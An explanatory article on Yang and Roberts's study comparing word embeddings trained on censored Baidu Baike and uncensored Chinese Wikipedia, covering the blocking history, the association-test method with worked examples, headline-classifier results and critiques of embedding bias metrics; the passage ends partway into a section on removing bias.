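# How encyclopedia censorship shapes language models: Yang and Roberts's study of Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia

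## How censorship shaped two Chinese encyclopedias, and how models learn from them

Language software learns how people use words from large collections of text, and governments can influence what those collections contain. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret E. Roberts of the University of California, San Diego, asked whether censorship in China affects such software. They compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, from two online encyclopedias. Baidu Baike is run by the Chinese search company Baidu under state censorship, while Chinese-language Wikipedia is uncensored but inaccessible from mainland China. In the Baidu Baike embeddings, words about democracy and protest generally had more negative associations, and words about the Communist Party and its leaders had more positive ones. Classifiers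 built on the two sets of embeddings also labeled some of the same news headlines differently.

The study appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Earlier research on bias in embeddings had dealt mostly with gender and race. A well-known 2016 paper took its title from an analogy found in embeddings, that man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker. Such biases come from the way people in general write. Yang and Roberts were interested in text that a government shapes on purpose, and they found very little work on the subject.

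### The blocking of Chinese Wikipedia

Chinese Wikipedia started in 2001, and the Chinese authorities have blocked it on and off since 2004. One block began in October 2005 and lasted about a year. From 2008 to 2015, mainland readers could open most of the site because the national filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, could block individual pages, such as those on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. As Wikipedia moved its traffic to encrypted connections, the censors could still see that someone was visiting the site but not which page, so they had to block all of it or none of it. On 19 May 2015 they blocked all of Chinese Wikipedia, and in April 2019 they extended the block to every other language.

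The 2015 block reduced Chinese Wikipedia's traffic by around 3 million page views a day, according to an estimate Yang and Roberts cite from earlier work by Roberts and a colleague. Hourly views fell from about 665,000 just before the block to about 422,000 just after, so roughly 35 percent of the traffic had come from the mainland. People can get around the firewall with a virtual private network, but few in mainland China use one.

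The 2005 block reduced the number of people writing Chinese Wikipedia as well as the number reading it, and even contributors outside the block wrote less. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, treated the block as a natural experiment and found that these contributors, who could still edit as before, cut their contributions by 42.8 percent on average. The usual theory of public goods predicts the opposite, that people will do more when the group shrinks because there are fewer others to leave the work to. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to the social rewards of contributing, which grow with the size of the group. In support, they found that the contributors who cared most about those rewards cut back the most.

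Censorship also affected Chinese Wikipedia's text, even though no censor reviews its edits. It removed mainland contributors and discouraged some of the rest, and those who remained were not a cross-section of Chinese speakers. Between April 2010 and March 2011, well before the full block, 37.8 percent of edits already came from Taiwan and 26.2 percent from Hong Kong, compared with 17.7 percent from the mainland. The site also faces political pressure. In September 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, banned seven users and reduced the privileges of twelve mainland-based administrators, citing concerns about infiltration. Chinese Wikipedia is uncensored in the sense that nobody has to approve a text before it appears, but its text is not a neutral sample of opinion.

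### Baidu Baike's editing rules and missing pages

Baidu launched Baidu Baike in April 2006, six months into China's long block of Wikipedia. It looks like Wikipedia and also relies on volunteers, but Baidu reviews edits before publishing them, whereas Wikipedia edits appear at once. Baidu Baike's editors must also register under their real names, which Wikipedia doesn't require, and this gives them a reason to avoid writing about dissidents. Yang and Roberts also found that editors of sensitive pages, which cover national leaders, other political figures, political information and the military, may cite only government media, such as the news agency Xinhua and the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*.

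The sourcing rule matters most for a program that learns from the text. Review and registration mainly keep material out, but a page based entirely on Xinhua is likely to repeat Xinhua's vocabulary as well as its facts, and an embedding records that vocabulary.

Yang and Roberts list events that have pages on Chinese Wikipedia but not on Baidu Baike, including the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protests) and the Democracy Wall, where people in Beijing posted calls for reform in the late 1970s. Baidu Baike also has no page for the legal activist Chen Guangcheng or for Wu'erkaixi, a student leader in 1989. When the researchers tried to create entries for "June Fourth Movement" and "Wu'erkaixi", the site automatically returned an error.

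Their list draws on *Who's the Boss?*, a 2013 comparison by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab used a script to look up 5,143 keywords on Chinese Wikipedia, Baidu Baike and Hudong, a rival Chinese encyclopedia. The keywords included popular topics and ones known to be sensitive, such as 840 terms that the social media site Sina Weibo had barred from its search. Baidu Baike returned a suitable article for 3,600 of the 5,143 keywords.

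The remaining 1,500 or so were not necessarily censored. The script could miss an article under another title, and Citizen Lab thought Wikipedia's choice of topics leaned toward Taiwan, so some of its subjects may interest mainland readers less. If a page was suppressed, the government, the company guarding itself against vague laws, or users who had learned what not to write could have been responsible. Citizen Lab considered this blurring of responsibility an intentional feature of the Chinese system.

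Other signs of censorship are stronger, though none is conclusive. In 2013, Wikipedia's article on the artist and dissident Ai Weiwei ran to more than 20,000 characters and Baidu Baike's to 2,000, even though the average Baidu Baike article in the sample was longer (12,679 characters against 8,174). Both sites lock certain pages against ordinary editors, but Wikipedia publishes a list of them and Citizen Lab could find no such list from Baidu. On some of Hudong's locked pages, people who tried to make changes got a message that "sensitive entries" were closed to editing.

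When Yang and Roberts tried to create a Baidu Baike entry on Wu'erkaixi, they got an automatic error, which means someone had barred the title in advance. A count of missing pages could not have shown this, since a page may be missing only because nobody cared to write it. It is unknown whether the government or Baidu barred the title, and Yang and Roberts say that without an internal list, one cannot tell how many missing pages are the direct result of government censorship. That limits how much of the eventual effect on a language model can be attributed to the state, but it makes little difference to what the model learns, because the page is absent either way.

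*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for researchers who study Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, raises a sharper objection to the whole comparison. It lists Baidu Baike among the sites that deliberately follow different policies from Wikipedia's, and warns that finding differences may therefore be trivial. The objection is partly fair, because an encyclopedia that accepts only state media on political subjects can be expected to read differently from one that doesn't. But the editing rules alone can't establish whether the difference remains after software converts millions of pages into numbers, or whether it then appears in products whose makers chose the text for other reasons.

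### Why model builders turned to Baidu Baike

The main reason was probably size. In 2013, by Citizen Lab's count, Baidu Baike had over 5 million articles and Chinese Wikipedia roughly 700,000. By October 2019 Baidu Baike had passed 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia, according to the *South China Morning Post* article *How Baidu built an encyclopedia with 16 times more Chinese entries*. Yang and Roberts use this comparison. Baidu claimed more than 30 million entries in 2025 and added BaiduWiki, an edition in other languages, in February 2026. Chinese Wikipedia had about 1.57 million articles in late November 2026. It has some 12,700 active editors, and China still blocks it.

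Yang and Roberts argue that the blocks contributed to this gap by weakening Wikipedia and strengthening its unblocked substitute. The study of the 2005 block supports at least the claim that blocking weakened Wikipedia. Citizen Lab accepted that blocking had played a part but gave more weight to Baidu's dominant search engine, which could send readers to its own encyclopedia. The two explanations are compatible. Raw counts also somewhat overstate Baidu Baike's lead, because it accepts many topics that Wikipedia would reject as too obscure and rewards its editors with points that they can exchange for goods. But a topic's obscurity doesn't matter for a program that learns from text. Such a program needs many examples of each word in use, and a larger encyclopedia supplies more of them.

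Yang and Roberts name two Chinese language models, both published in 2019, whose developers used Baidu Baike: ERNIE, from Baidu itself, and NEZHA, from the telecommunications company Huawei. They suggest that its size perhaps attracted developers. Earlier research had also found that embeddings from Baidu Baike did better on certain tasks than embeddings from other sources. A developer could therefore choose the censored text for technical reasons, without any political intention.

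### How a word becomes a list of numbers

A computer cannot calculate with the word "election", so a program first has to replace it with numbers. The simplest way is to give every word in the dictionary its own slot and record whether a text contains it. This works for some purposes, but it treats every pair of words as equally different, so "purse" is as far from "handbag" as from "airplane". A word embedding instead gives each word a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point. Words with similar uses have arrows that point in similar directions.

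The arrangement comes from the text itself. Word2Vec, the method behind the study's embeddings, starts by giving each word a vector of random numbers. It then moves through the corpus, the body of text it learns from, one word at a time, adjusting the vectors slightly so that each word better predicts the few words on either side of it. "Purse" and "handbag" both appear near words like "leather", "strap" and "wallet", so after millions of adjustments their vectors end up close together. Neighbouring words are the program's only information about what a word means or whether it is a good thing.

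An editing rule can affect word vectors by changing the text a program learns from. If most sentences about protest in a corpus come from state media, the words around "protest" will mostly be the ones state media use with it. If a corpus has hardly any sentences about a dissident, the program has little text to learn from, and the vector for that name may reveal little about how anyone regards the person.

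To compare two vectors, researchers commonly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The higher the figure, the more similar the ways in which the corpus uses the two words. For vectors u and v with two numbers each, the formula is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂) / (|u| × |v|)

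where |u| is the length of the vector, √(u₁² + u₂²).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two corpora both give "stability" the vector (1, 0) and "chaos" the vector (0, 1), but "democracy" is (4, 3) in the first corpus and (3, 4) in the second. Both vectors for "democracy" have length 5, because 4² + 3² = 25. In the first corpus, the cosine similarity of "democracy" to "stability" is (4 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 5 = 0.8, and to "chaos" it is (4 × 0 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 0.6. In the second corpus, these values are swapped. So "democracy" is used more like "stability" in the first corpus and more like "chaos" in the second. Doubling a vector, say from (4, 3) to (8, 6), doesn't change its cosine similarity to other vectors, because the angles between them stay the same.

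Real embeddings have more dimensions. Those in the study have 300 numbers per word, so the formula adds 300 products instead of two. A person can't interpret any single number on its own, which is why the study bases its association scores on comparing many pairs of words.

Good word vectors take more text and computing to produce than most applications have. Someone who wants to sort customer reviews may have a few thousand labelled examples, too few to teach a program what the rarer words mean. Developers commonly downloaded pre-trained embeddings, which a company or research group had learned from a large corpus and given away, and built their applications on them. Facebook, for example, offered embeddings in 294 languages, all trained on Wikipedia. Yang and Roberts took their two sets from a similar public collection, whose makers had run the same algorithm on both encyclopedias. Reusing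 embeddings saves money and usually improves accuracy, but it also carries the encyclopedia's associations into the review sorter, even if its developer has never read the encyclopedia.

Embeddings of this type are an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, so "apple" has the same vector in a sentence about fruit as in one about phones. Current language models learn their own vectors during training and compute a new one for each word from the sentence around it. ERNIE and NEZHA already did this in 2019. Yang and Roberts thought the discrepancies they found would probably affect newer models too, but they tested only fixed vectors.

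## How the two sets of embeddings treat political words

Yang and Roberts tested whether political words appear in more favourable contexts in one encyclopedia than in the other. They sorted the words into ten categories and predicted which encyclopedia would treat each category more favourably. They then measured how similar the words were to positive and negative terms in each set of embeddings. Most of the predictions held, but six of the ten held on only one of the study's two lists of positive and negative terms. It is harder to establish what caused the differences than to show that they exist, because the encyclopedias also differ in ways other than censorship.

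### The embeddings and the word lists

The embeddings come from *Analogical Reasoning on Chinese Morphological and Semantic Relations* (2018), a study by Li, Zhao and colleagues of how well word vectors solve analogy puzzles in Chinese. The Baidu Baike corpus had 745 million tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks) and the Chinese Wikipedia corpus had 223 million. Li and colleagues also trained embeddings on 668 million tokens from seven decades of *People's Daily*, and Yang and Roberts used these as a benchmark for openly official language.

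Every corpus went through the same steps. One program converted the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong into the simplified ones used on the mainland, and another split the sentences into words, since written Chinese has no spaces. Word2Vec then ran on each corpus with the same settings. Apart from some randomness in training, any difference between the sets of embeddings therefore comes from the texts, including their unequal length.

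Yang and Roberts standardised each of the 300 dimensions to put the two encyclopedias' vectors on a common scale. They tested only words that had a vector in both.

The words being tested are called target words. To list them for a concept such as democracy, the researchers took the 50 words with the highest cosine similarity to it in each encyclopedia, so that neither encyclopedia alone defined the concept. Three native speakers of Chinese then removed the words that didn't belong. The lists overlap, because words close to "democracy" are often close to "freedom" or "election" too. They also vary in length, and the list for the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has only eight words.

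Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to be more negative than Wikipedia about freedom, democracy, elections, collective action such as protest, and "negative figures", people the state denounces. They expected it to be more positive about social control, surveillance, the CCP, historical events, and "positive figures", people the state praises.

Yang and Roberts measured favourability against two lists of attribute words. The first, the propaganda attributes, contains terms that studies of Chinese propaganda associate with these subjects, with stability and prosperity on the positive side and chaos and decline on the negative. It tests a specific idea about how the Party describes politics. The second, the evaluative attributes, comes from a general Chinese dictionary of positive and negative terms. It serves as a check on the first because the researchers did not compile it with their predictions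 in mind.

### How the test works

Yang and Roberts adapted the Word Embedding Association Test, which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to look for human-like biases in word vectors. The original test compares two groups of target words, such as male and female names, within one set of embeddings. Yang and Roberts instead compared the same target words across two sets.

Each target word t gets a score from its cosine similarity to the positive attribute words, A, and the negative ones, B:

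s(t, A, B) = mean of cos(t, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(t, b) over all b in B

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A contains only "stability" and "prosperity" and B only "chaos" and "decline", and that the target word is "election":

| | stability | prosperity | chaos | decline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Baike | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 |
| Wikipedia | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 − 0.23 = 0.07 |

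"Election" is slightly closer to the negative words in Baidu Baike and slightly closer to the positive ones in Wikipedia. The calculation doesn't directly compare the two vectors for "election", which would mean little because each training run arranges its dimensions differently.

The effect size summarises a whole category:

effect size = (mean score in Baidu Baike − mean score in Wikipedia) / standard deviation of all the scores

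If the category has a second word, "ballot", with scores of 0.11 in Baidu Baike and 0.23 in Wikipedia, the mean scores are 0.03 and 0.15. The four scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the effect size is (0.03 − 0.15) / 0.10 = −1.2. A negative effect size means that Baidu Baike is less favourable than Wikipedia, but both can still be favourable, as in this example, where both means are above zero.

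A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce such a result. It repeatedly shuffles the Baidu Baike and Wikipedia labels on the vectors and recalculates the difference each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

### The results

On each attribute list, seven of the ten categories differed in the predicted direction with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Only four categories did so on both lists.

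| Category | Predicted treatment in Baidu Baike, relative to Wikipedia | Prediction held at p ≤ 0.05 on |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | More negative | One list |
| Democracy | More negative | Both lists |
| Election | More negative | One list |
| Collective Action | More negative | One list |
| Negative Figures | More negative | One list |
| Social Control | More positive | Both lists |
| Surveillance | More positive | One list (evaluative) |
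| CCP | More positive | Both lists |
| Historical Events | More positive | One list |
| Positive Figures | More positive | Both lists |

Measured with the propaganda attributes, the effect size was −0.62 for Freedom, −0.50 for Democracy and 1.05 for CCP. This means the average democracy word scored half a standard deviation lower in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, while the average CCP word scored about one standard deviation higher.

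The result for surveillance depended most visibly on the choice of attribute list. The effect size was 0.09 with the propaganda attributes (p = 0.32), which is no detectable difference, and 0.73 with the evaluative ones. These scores fit two explanations. Baidu Baike may describe surveillance approvingly without linking it to stability or prosperity, or it may have more pages on security cameras and similar products, written with the praise typical of product descriptions.

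*WIRED* summarised the study by saying that "democracy" was closer to "chaos" in the Baidu Baike embeddings. That pair of words comes from a simplified illustration of the method. Roberts called the choice between "stability" and "chaos" "a really simple example" in a talk for the Center for the Governance of AI, *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship’s Implications for Artificial Intelligence*. The study's finding is an average over many democracy words and many attribute words. The average is lower for Baidu Baike than for Wikipedia, but it doesn't show that "democracy" is closer to "chaos" than to "stability" in either set of embeddings.

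The prediction for denounced figures held on one list and failed on the other. Yang and Roberts attribute the failure to a lack of text, because Baidu Baike has so little about these people that their vectors are not strongly associated with either kind of attribute word. Jeffrey Ding, the researcher who responded to Roberts's talk, asked why one would expect a negative portrayal of people whom the censors had erased, when a neutral one seemed more likely. His objection is a good one, because if censorship can explain both a negative portrayal and the absence of one, the results for this category provide little evidence about whether censorship is at work. Yang and Roberts could have tested their explanation by checking whether the names with the fewest mentions also had the weakest associations.

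Rarity can also distort such names' scores. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022), a study of personal names in American text, concludes that the negative associations of names in embeddings predict racial animus only through how often the names occur. Li and colleagues list a minimum of 50 occurrences for a word in their training settings, so a dissident whom Baidu Baike hardly mentions may have no vector there, and Yang and Roberts then had to drop the name. Their test can detect hostile or flattering descriptions but not the complete absence of a name, so it probably misses some of the most heavily censored subjects.

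The paper reports no correction for multiple tests, and about one in twenty tests at the 0.05 level can be expected to be significant by chance alone. Here fourteen of the twenty were significant, all in directions chosen beforehand. Because the categories overlap, these results are weaker evidence than fourteen independent ones would be, but chance is still a poor explanation for the overall pattern. Chance is a more plausible explanation for any single category that was significant on only one list.

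### Criticism of association tests

Other work raises doubts about what these tests' scores measure, partly because the results can depend on the choice of attribute words. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) found that "door" had a significantly more male association than "curtain" when they used the attributes "masculine" and "feminine", but a significantly more female one when they used "woman" and "man". Results are easy to manipulate with only one attribute word on each side, as in that test, and Yang and Roberts used longer lists. But their results for Surveillance show that two reasonable lists can still give conflicting results. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) reproduces earlier research with a similar message, that researchers should examine such lists closely because word choice can make the measurements unstable.

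Word frequency can also distort the scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, for embeddings of this type, a word with no real leaning scores zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. Pairs like "man" and "woman" are roughly equal in frequency, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, using the same score as Yang and Roberts. They deleted random sentences containing "he" from English Wikipedia until the word was rare, left "she" almost as common as before, and retrained the embeddings. With the GloVe training method, words such as "war" and "battle" then appeared to lean female. With the version of Word2Vec that Li and colleagues used, the distortion was mostly confined to very common words.

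Word frequency could distort the results if, for example, "chaos" is rarer relative to "stability" in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia. But a shift that moved every target word the same way could not make democracy words look worse and Party words look better at once, so the study's opposite predictions for the two groups rule out this simplest kind of distortion.

The results don't rule out a difference in scale between the two sets of embeddings. According to *The SAME score* (2022), which proposes an alternative measure, the scores of individual words are not comparable in magnitude, and the association test is not sufficient for comparing the amount of bias in different embeddings. Suppose that Baidu Baike's vectors merely place positive and negative attribute words further apart, making every score there larger in absolute terms. Even if democracy words scored below zero and Party words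 above zero in both encyclopedias, democracy words would look more negative in Baidu Baike and Party words more positive.

Non-political control words would help settle this. If disease names also scored lower in Baidu Baike and festival names higher, the political results would look like an effect of scale. Yang and Roberts report no such controls. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, found the same omission in many studies of bias in embeddings. When they added neutral words to well-known tests for religious, gender and racial bias, many of the neutral words were as similar to the target words as the supposedly biased ones.

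Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also object to averaging the similarities before testing them, because this hides how much they vary. They randomly generated similarities for two groups of eight words, with no real difference between the groups, and picked an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. In that sample, the groups' average similarity to one set of attribute words differed by only about 0.03, and their similarity to the other set did not differ significantly.

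This criticism applies most directly to the CCP category, which has the largest reported effect and only eight words. With eight independent scores from each encyclopedia, effects of around 0.5 in either direction would be common by chance. The permutation test accounts for that, and the category passed it on both lists. But the test treats the eight words as independent. Words for the same party occur in similar sentences and have similar vectors, so there is less evidence than the test assumes, and the p-value is probably too low. The longer lists of near neighbours have the same problem, though less severely.

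Training also adds noise. *Frankly Speaking* (2026), a study of how members of the US Congress write about election integrity, notes that two separately trained models will place the same word in different positions even if its use hasn't changed. Yang and Roberts avoid the worst of this by calculating each score within a single set of embeddings. But they had only one set per encyclopedia, so they couldn't measure how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

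These criticisms cast more doubt on the exact effect sizes than on the general pattern. The two sets of embeddings differ in opposite directions for democracy and the CCP, as predicted, on two independently compiled lists, and none of the problems above would obviously produce that result by itself. The most serious gap is the lack of control words, which someone could test using the same public embeddings.

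### Whether censorship caused the differences

Yang and Roberts say they cannot isolate the effect of censorship. Allan Dafoe, who chaired Roberts's talk, made the same point and suggested fear or a different group of contributors as other possible causes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that similarity between embeddings reflects topic, style and authorship as well as the concept a researcher wants to measure, unless the researcher separates them. Baidu Baike and Wikipedia differ in all three.

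The most obvious alternative explanation for the differences between the embeddings is who wrote each encyclopedia. Mainland writers dominate Baidu Baike, while most Chinese Wikipedia contributors come from elsewhere, and the two groups may hold different views. Yang and Roberts reply that censorship also affects who edits, since the block drove mainland contributors away from Wikipedia. This is true, but people in Taiwan and Hong Kong would probably write differently about the Party even if China had never blocked the site, so authorship is only partly a result of censorship.

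In the talk, Roberts described a more direct check that is not in the published paper, a survey of about 1,000 people in mainland China. For each target word, respondents saw the attribute word closest to it in Baidu Baike and the one closest in Wikipedia, and chose the better description. Neither encyclopedia matched their choices better overall. If Baidu Baike simply reflected mainland opinion, respondents should have chosen its words more often. The survey is evidence against that explanation, although respondents may have been cautious about political questions, and the people who write encyclopedias are not typical of the public.

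The Wikimedia Foundation told Fast Company Middle East that Wikipedia editors it banned in 2021 had been coordinating to bias the encyclopedia towards a pro-Beijing viewpoint. Any bias they introduced before the embeddings appeared in 2018 would have made the two encyclopedias more alike and the measured differences smaller.

Word vectors can differ because their source texts cover different topics, even if the texts express the same opinions. Using vectors from *People's Daily*, Li and colleagues solved 69.4 percent of their analogies about geography, such as capitals and currencies, but only 1.9 percent of those about history, such as dynasties and emperors. With Baidu Baike's vectors, they solved 41.4 percent of the geography analogies and 34.5 percent of the history ones. The newspaper's results reflect how much more often it mentions capitals than emperors. Similarly, "election" would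 have different neighbours in an encyclopedia with many articles on Taiwanese campaigns than in one with many on village committees, even if both described their subjects fairly.

The meaning of a word can also vary by region, and converting traditional characters to simplified ones does not remove these differences. *Tudou*, for example, means potato on the mainland but often means peanut in Taiwan. Ding pointed out a similar problem with *minzhu*, the word for democracy, which the Party has adopted and placed second in its list of twelve core values in 2013. Official text should therefore often use the word approvingly, which would work against the study's prediction. Roberts answered that the category also contains many related words, some of which might behave differently. A breakdown by word would show whether the negative result comes from *minzhu* or from the other words.

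The Baidu Baike corpus is more than three times as large as the Wikipedia one, and its vectors did better on most types of analogy, including history, where Wikipedia's vectors solved 12.5 percent of the analogies. Training on a smaller corpus produces noisier vectors, which would tend to blur Wikipedia's associations, but it is hard to see why the noise would make democracy look better and the CCP look worse. Yang and Roberts could have checked whether corpus size mattered by training vectors on a random third of Baidu Baike.

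Ding and Dafoe suggested a cleaner way to isolate the effect of censorship, using posts from the social media site Weibo. Researchers have collected posts there before the censors could delete them, so one could train one model on all the posts and another on only those that survived. The writers, dates and regional vocabulary would be the same for both models, and only the deletions would differ. Roberts liked the idea but noted that it would miss self-censorship, because posts that people were afraid to write would be missing from both collections.

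## Effects on a headline classifier, and whether the bias can be removed

Association scores describe only the word vectors, so Yang and Roberts also tested programs that use them. They built sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive or negative, on the two sets of embeddings and compared how they labelled the same headlines. The Baidu Baike versions gave headlines about freedom and democracy more negative labels, but the gap was small in the most accurate classifier.

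### The headline experiment

The researchers trained the classifiers on 5,000 hand-labelled headlines from TNEWS, a public collection of Chinese news headlines on general subjects. They then tested the classifiers on 12,669 headlines collected from Google News in July and August 2020, each containing one of the target words, and compared the results with human labels.

Yang and Roberts represented each headline as the average of its word vectors, once using the Baidu Baike embeddings and once using the Wikipedia ones. They trained three kinds of classifier on each version. Naive Bayes is a simple probability calculation, a support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates positive and negative examples, and TextCNN is a small neural network. The headlines and labels were identical, so any difference between the two versions of a classifier had to come from the embeddings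 or from randomness in training.

A single word can change a headline's label, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, and both versions of a classifier have learned to label a headline positive when the average of its word vectors has a larger first number than second. "Democracy" is (4, 3) in one set of embeddings and (3, 4) in the other. If a two-word headline pairs it with a word that is (2, 2) in both sets, the averages are (3, 2.5) and (2.5, 3), so only the first version labels the headline positive. If the other word is (6, 2) in both sets, the averages are (5, 2.5) and (4.5, 3), and both versions label it positive. The choice of embeddings matters most when the other words in a headline don't clearly make it positive or negative.

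Overall accuracy hardly differed between the two sets of embeddings. TextCNN, the most accurate of the three classifiers, matched the human label for 82.84 percent of headlines with the Baidu Baike embeddings and 81.60 percent with the Wikipedia ones. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had a slight reason to choose the censored source.

Two classifiers can be equally accurate but err in different directions, so the researchers also compared errors by category. They subtracted the human label from the classifier's label, so a negative result means the classifier was too unfavourable and a positive one means it was too favourable. They then used a mixed effects model, a type of regression for grouped observations, to estimate how far the Baidu Baike errors were above or below the Wikipedia errors in each category. The main analysis used only positive and negative headlines.

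For Freedom, the difference was −0.13 with Naive Bayes, −0.06 with the SVM and −0.04 with TextCNN. Yang and Roberts don't state in the paper how they coded the labels, but in her talk for the Center for the Governance of AI, Roberts gave the values as −1 for negative and +1 for positive. If the published figures use the same coding, changing a headline from positive to negative lowers its score by 2, so the Baidu Baike version labelled about 6.5 percentage points fewer freedom headlines positive with Naive Bayes and about 2 points fewer with TextCNN.

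Roberts reported that, as expected, all three classifiers generally gave less favourable labels to headlines about democracy or protest and more favourable ones to headlines about the Party. Headlines about surveillance showed no effect, even though surveillance had shown a large difference on the evaluative attributes.

The results are weaker when the test includes neutral headlines. TextCNN, the best of the three classifiers, no longer shows statistically significant differences for freedom, democracy and collective action. Real news services have to handle neutral headlines, so this test is closer to practical use than the main one, and it leaves little evidence that TextCNN would treat these subjects differently.

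### Disagreement is not always error

The category comparison shows which version leans more negative, but not which is more often wrong. Both versions' errors are measured against the same human label, which cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other:

(Baidu Baike label − human label) − (Wikipedia label − human label) = Baidu Baike label − Wikipedia label

The two versions disagreed on a headline about Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoping that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Wikipedia version labelled it positive, which seems the more natural reading, and the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. They split the same way on a headline about who was shamed by democratization in the kingdom of Bhutan, but the human label was negative, so the Wikipedia version was wrong. The Baidu Baike version also matched the human label on a headline about "cancel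 culture". Yang and Roberts took their published examples from the Naive Bayes models, which had the widest gap on freedom, so such disagreements are probably less common with TextCNN.

The Wikipedia embeddings therefore can't be treated as a correct baseline. They may lead a classifier to rate any headline containing "democracy" too positively, just as the Baidu Baike embeddings may lead it to rate such headlines too negatively.

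### What the experiment did not test

All the classifiers learned from the same 5,000 headlines. Dafoe, the talk's chair, suggested plotting the bias against the amount of training data, to see whether it fades quickly or persists. Roberts expected the embeddings to matter less as the training data grew. Such a plot would help a developer judge whether labelling more headlines would solve the problem.

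Yang and Roberts did not test a deployed product, measure any effect on users, or try BERT-type models, which do not rely on fixed vectors. Roberts suggested that censored data could influence predictive text, recommendation systems and search engines. She also thought it could backfire on the state, because a moderation program trained on text without forbidden subjects might be worse at recognising them, and a program for monitoring public opinion might measure it inaccurately. She said the researchers had not yet shown the effect on moderation.

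### Does bias in embeddings predict bias in applications?

Evidence from gender and race suggests that association scores often don't predict how programs behave, so the scores for democracy and the Party may not be informative about untested products. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared association scores with the behaviour of hundreds of trained models. They made embeddings more or less biased, then used them for hate speech detection and for coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to). They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages, and in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative. They advised researchers to test applications directly.

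Part of the problem was a mismatch between the tests. A score for whether embeddings link men with mathematics may be a poor predictor of whether a program assumes that doctors are men. Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the comparison in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, using word lists drawn from the application's own test data. The correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.91 for coreference but stayed weak for hate speech, between −0.23 and 0.33.

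Katô and Miyao suggest that the difference lies in the tasks. The coreference test depends on the link between a pronoun and an occupation, which is close to what an association score measures. But a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a post hateful, because the other words matter too. Headline sentiment is more like hate speech, so the association scores are a poor basis for predicting it. This weakens any inference from the scores to untested products, but not the headline experiment, which measured an application directly.

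In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with RoBERTa, a BERT-type model. They trained copies of it further on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then trained every copy on the same labelled examples of hate speech and misinformation. Overall performance was again about the same, but the copies differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups and misinformation from particular sources. The political leaning of a corpus can therefore affect newer models too, although these corpora differed in partisanship, not censorship.

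Large language models usually take their task from a written prompt, and how much bias they show depends on what other information they have. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of at least 0.94 between models' gender bias about occupations before and after prompting, though it used the same measure both times, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. When a sentence left it unclear which of two workers a pronoun referred to, the rate at which Llama 3 8B chose an occupation differed by an average of 48.7 percentage points between male and female pronouns. The difference was only 7.3 points when the grammar made the answer clear.

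In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) gave eight recent models much more information. Seven of them linked elite Chilean surnames with high status more than they did common surnames. The models then scored applicants for jobs, fellowships and similar opportunities, using files that were identical except for the name. An elite surname had too small an effect to matter in practice in five models, and it gave no clear advantage in the other three. The strength of a model's association between surnames and status correlated at only 0.20 with the effect of surnames on its decisions, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

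A headline contains only a few words, so it resembles the unclear sentences more than the full applications. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, found that political associations affect how models read short texts like these. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news and asked seven models how each sentence portrayed the person. The name should not affect the answer, but it did in all six languages, including Chinese. The bias was weaker in Chinese than in English, French or Spanish, and stronger in larger models. The models' training text is not public, so the experiment cannot show whether censorship or anything else in that text caused the bias.

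A model's general political leaning is a less reliable guide. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, told models to adopt various political roles and found that this changed hate speech detection only modestly. Model size and the group targeted had larger effects, and the changes didn't depend simply on whether the role was left-wing or right-wing.

### Why political bias is hard to remove

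Researchers can reduce gender bias in embeddings by changing the corpus before training. For example, they can delete some of the sentences that describe women as housekeepers, so that "he" and "she" appear with the job at more similar rates. They can also adjust the vectors after training, moving "she" closer to "analyst" and further from "housekeeper".

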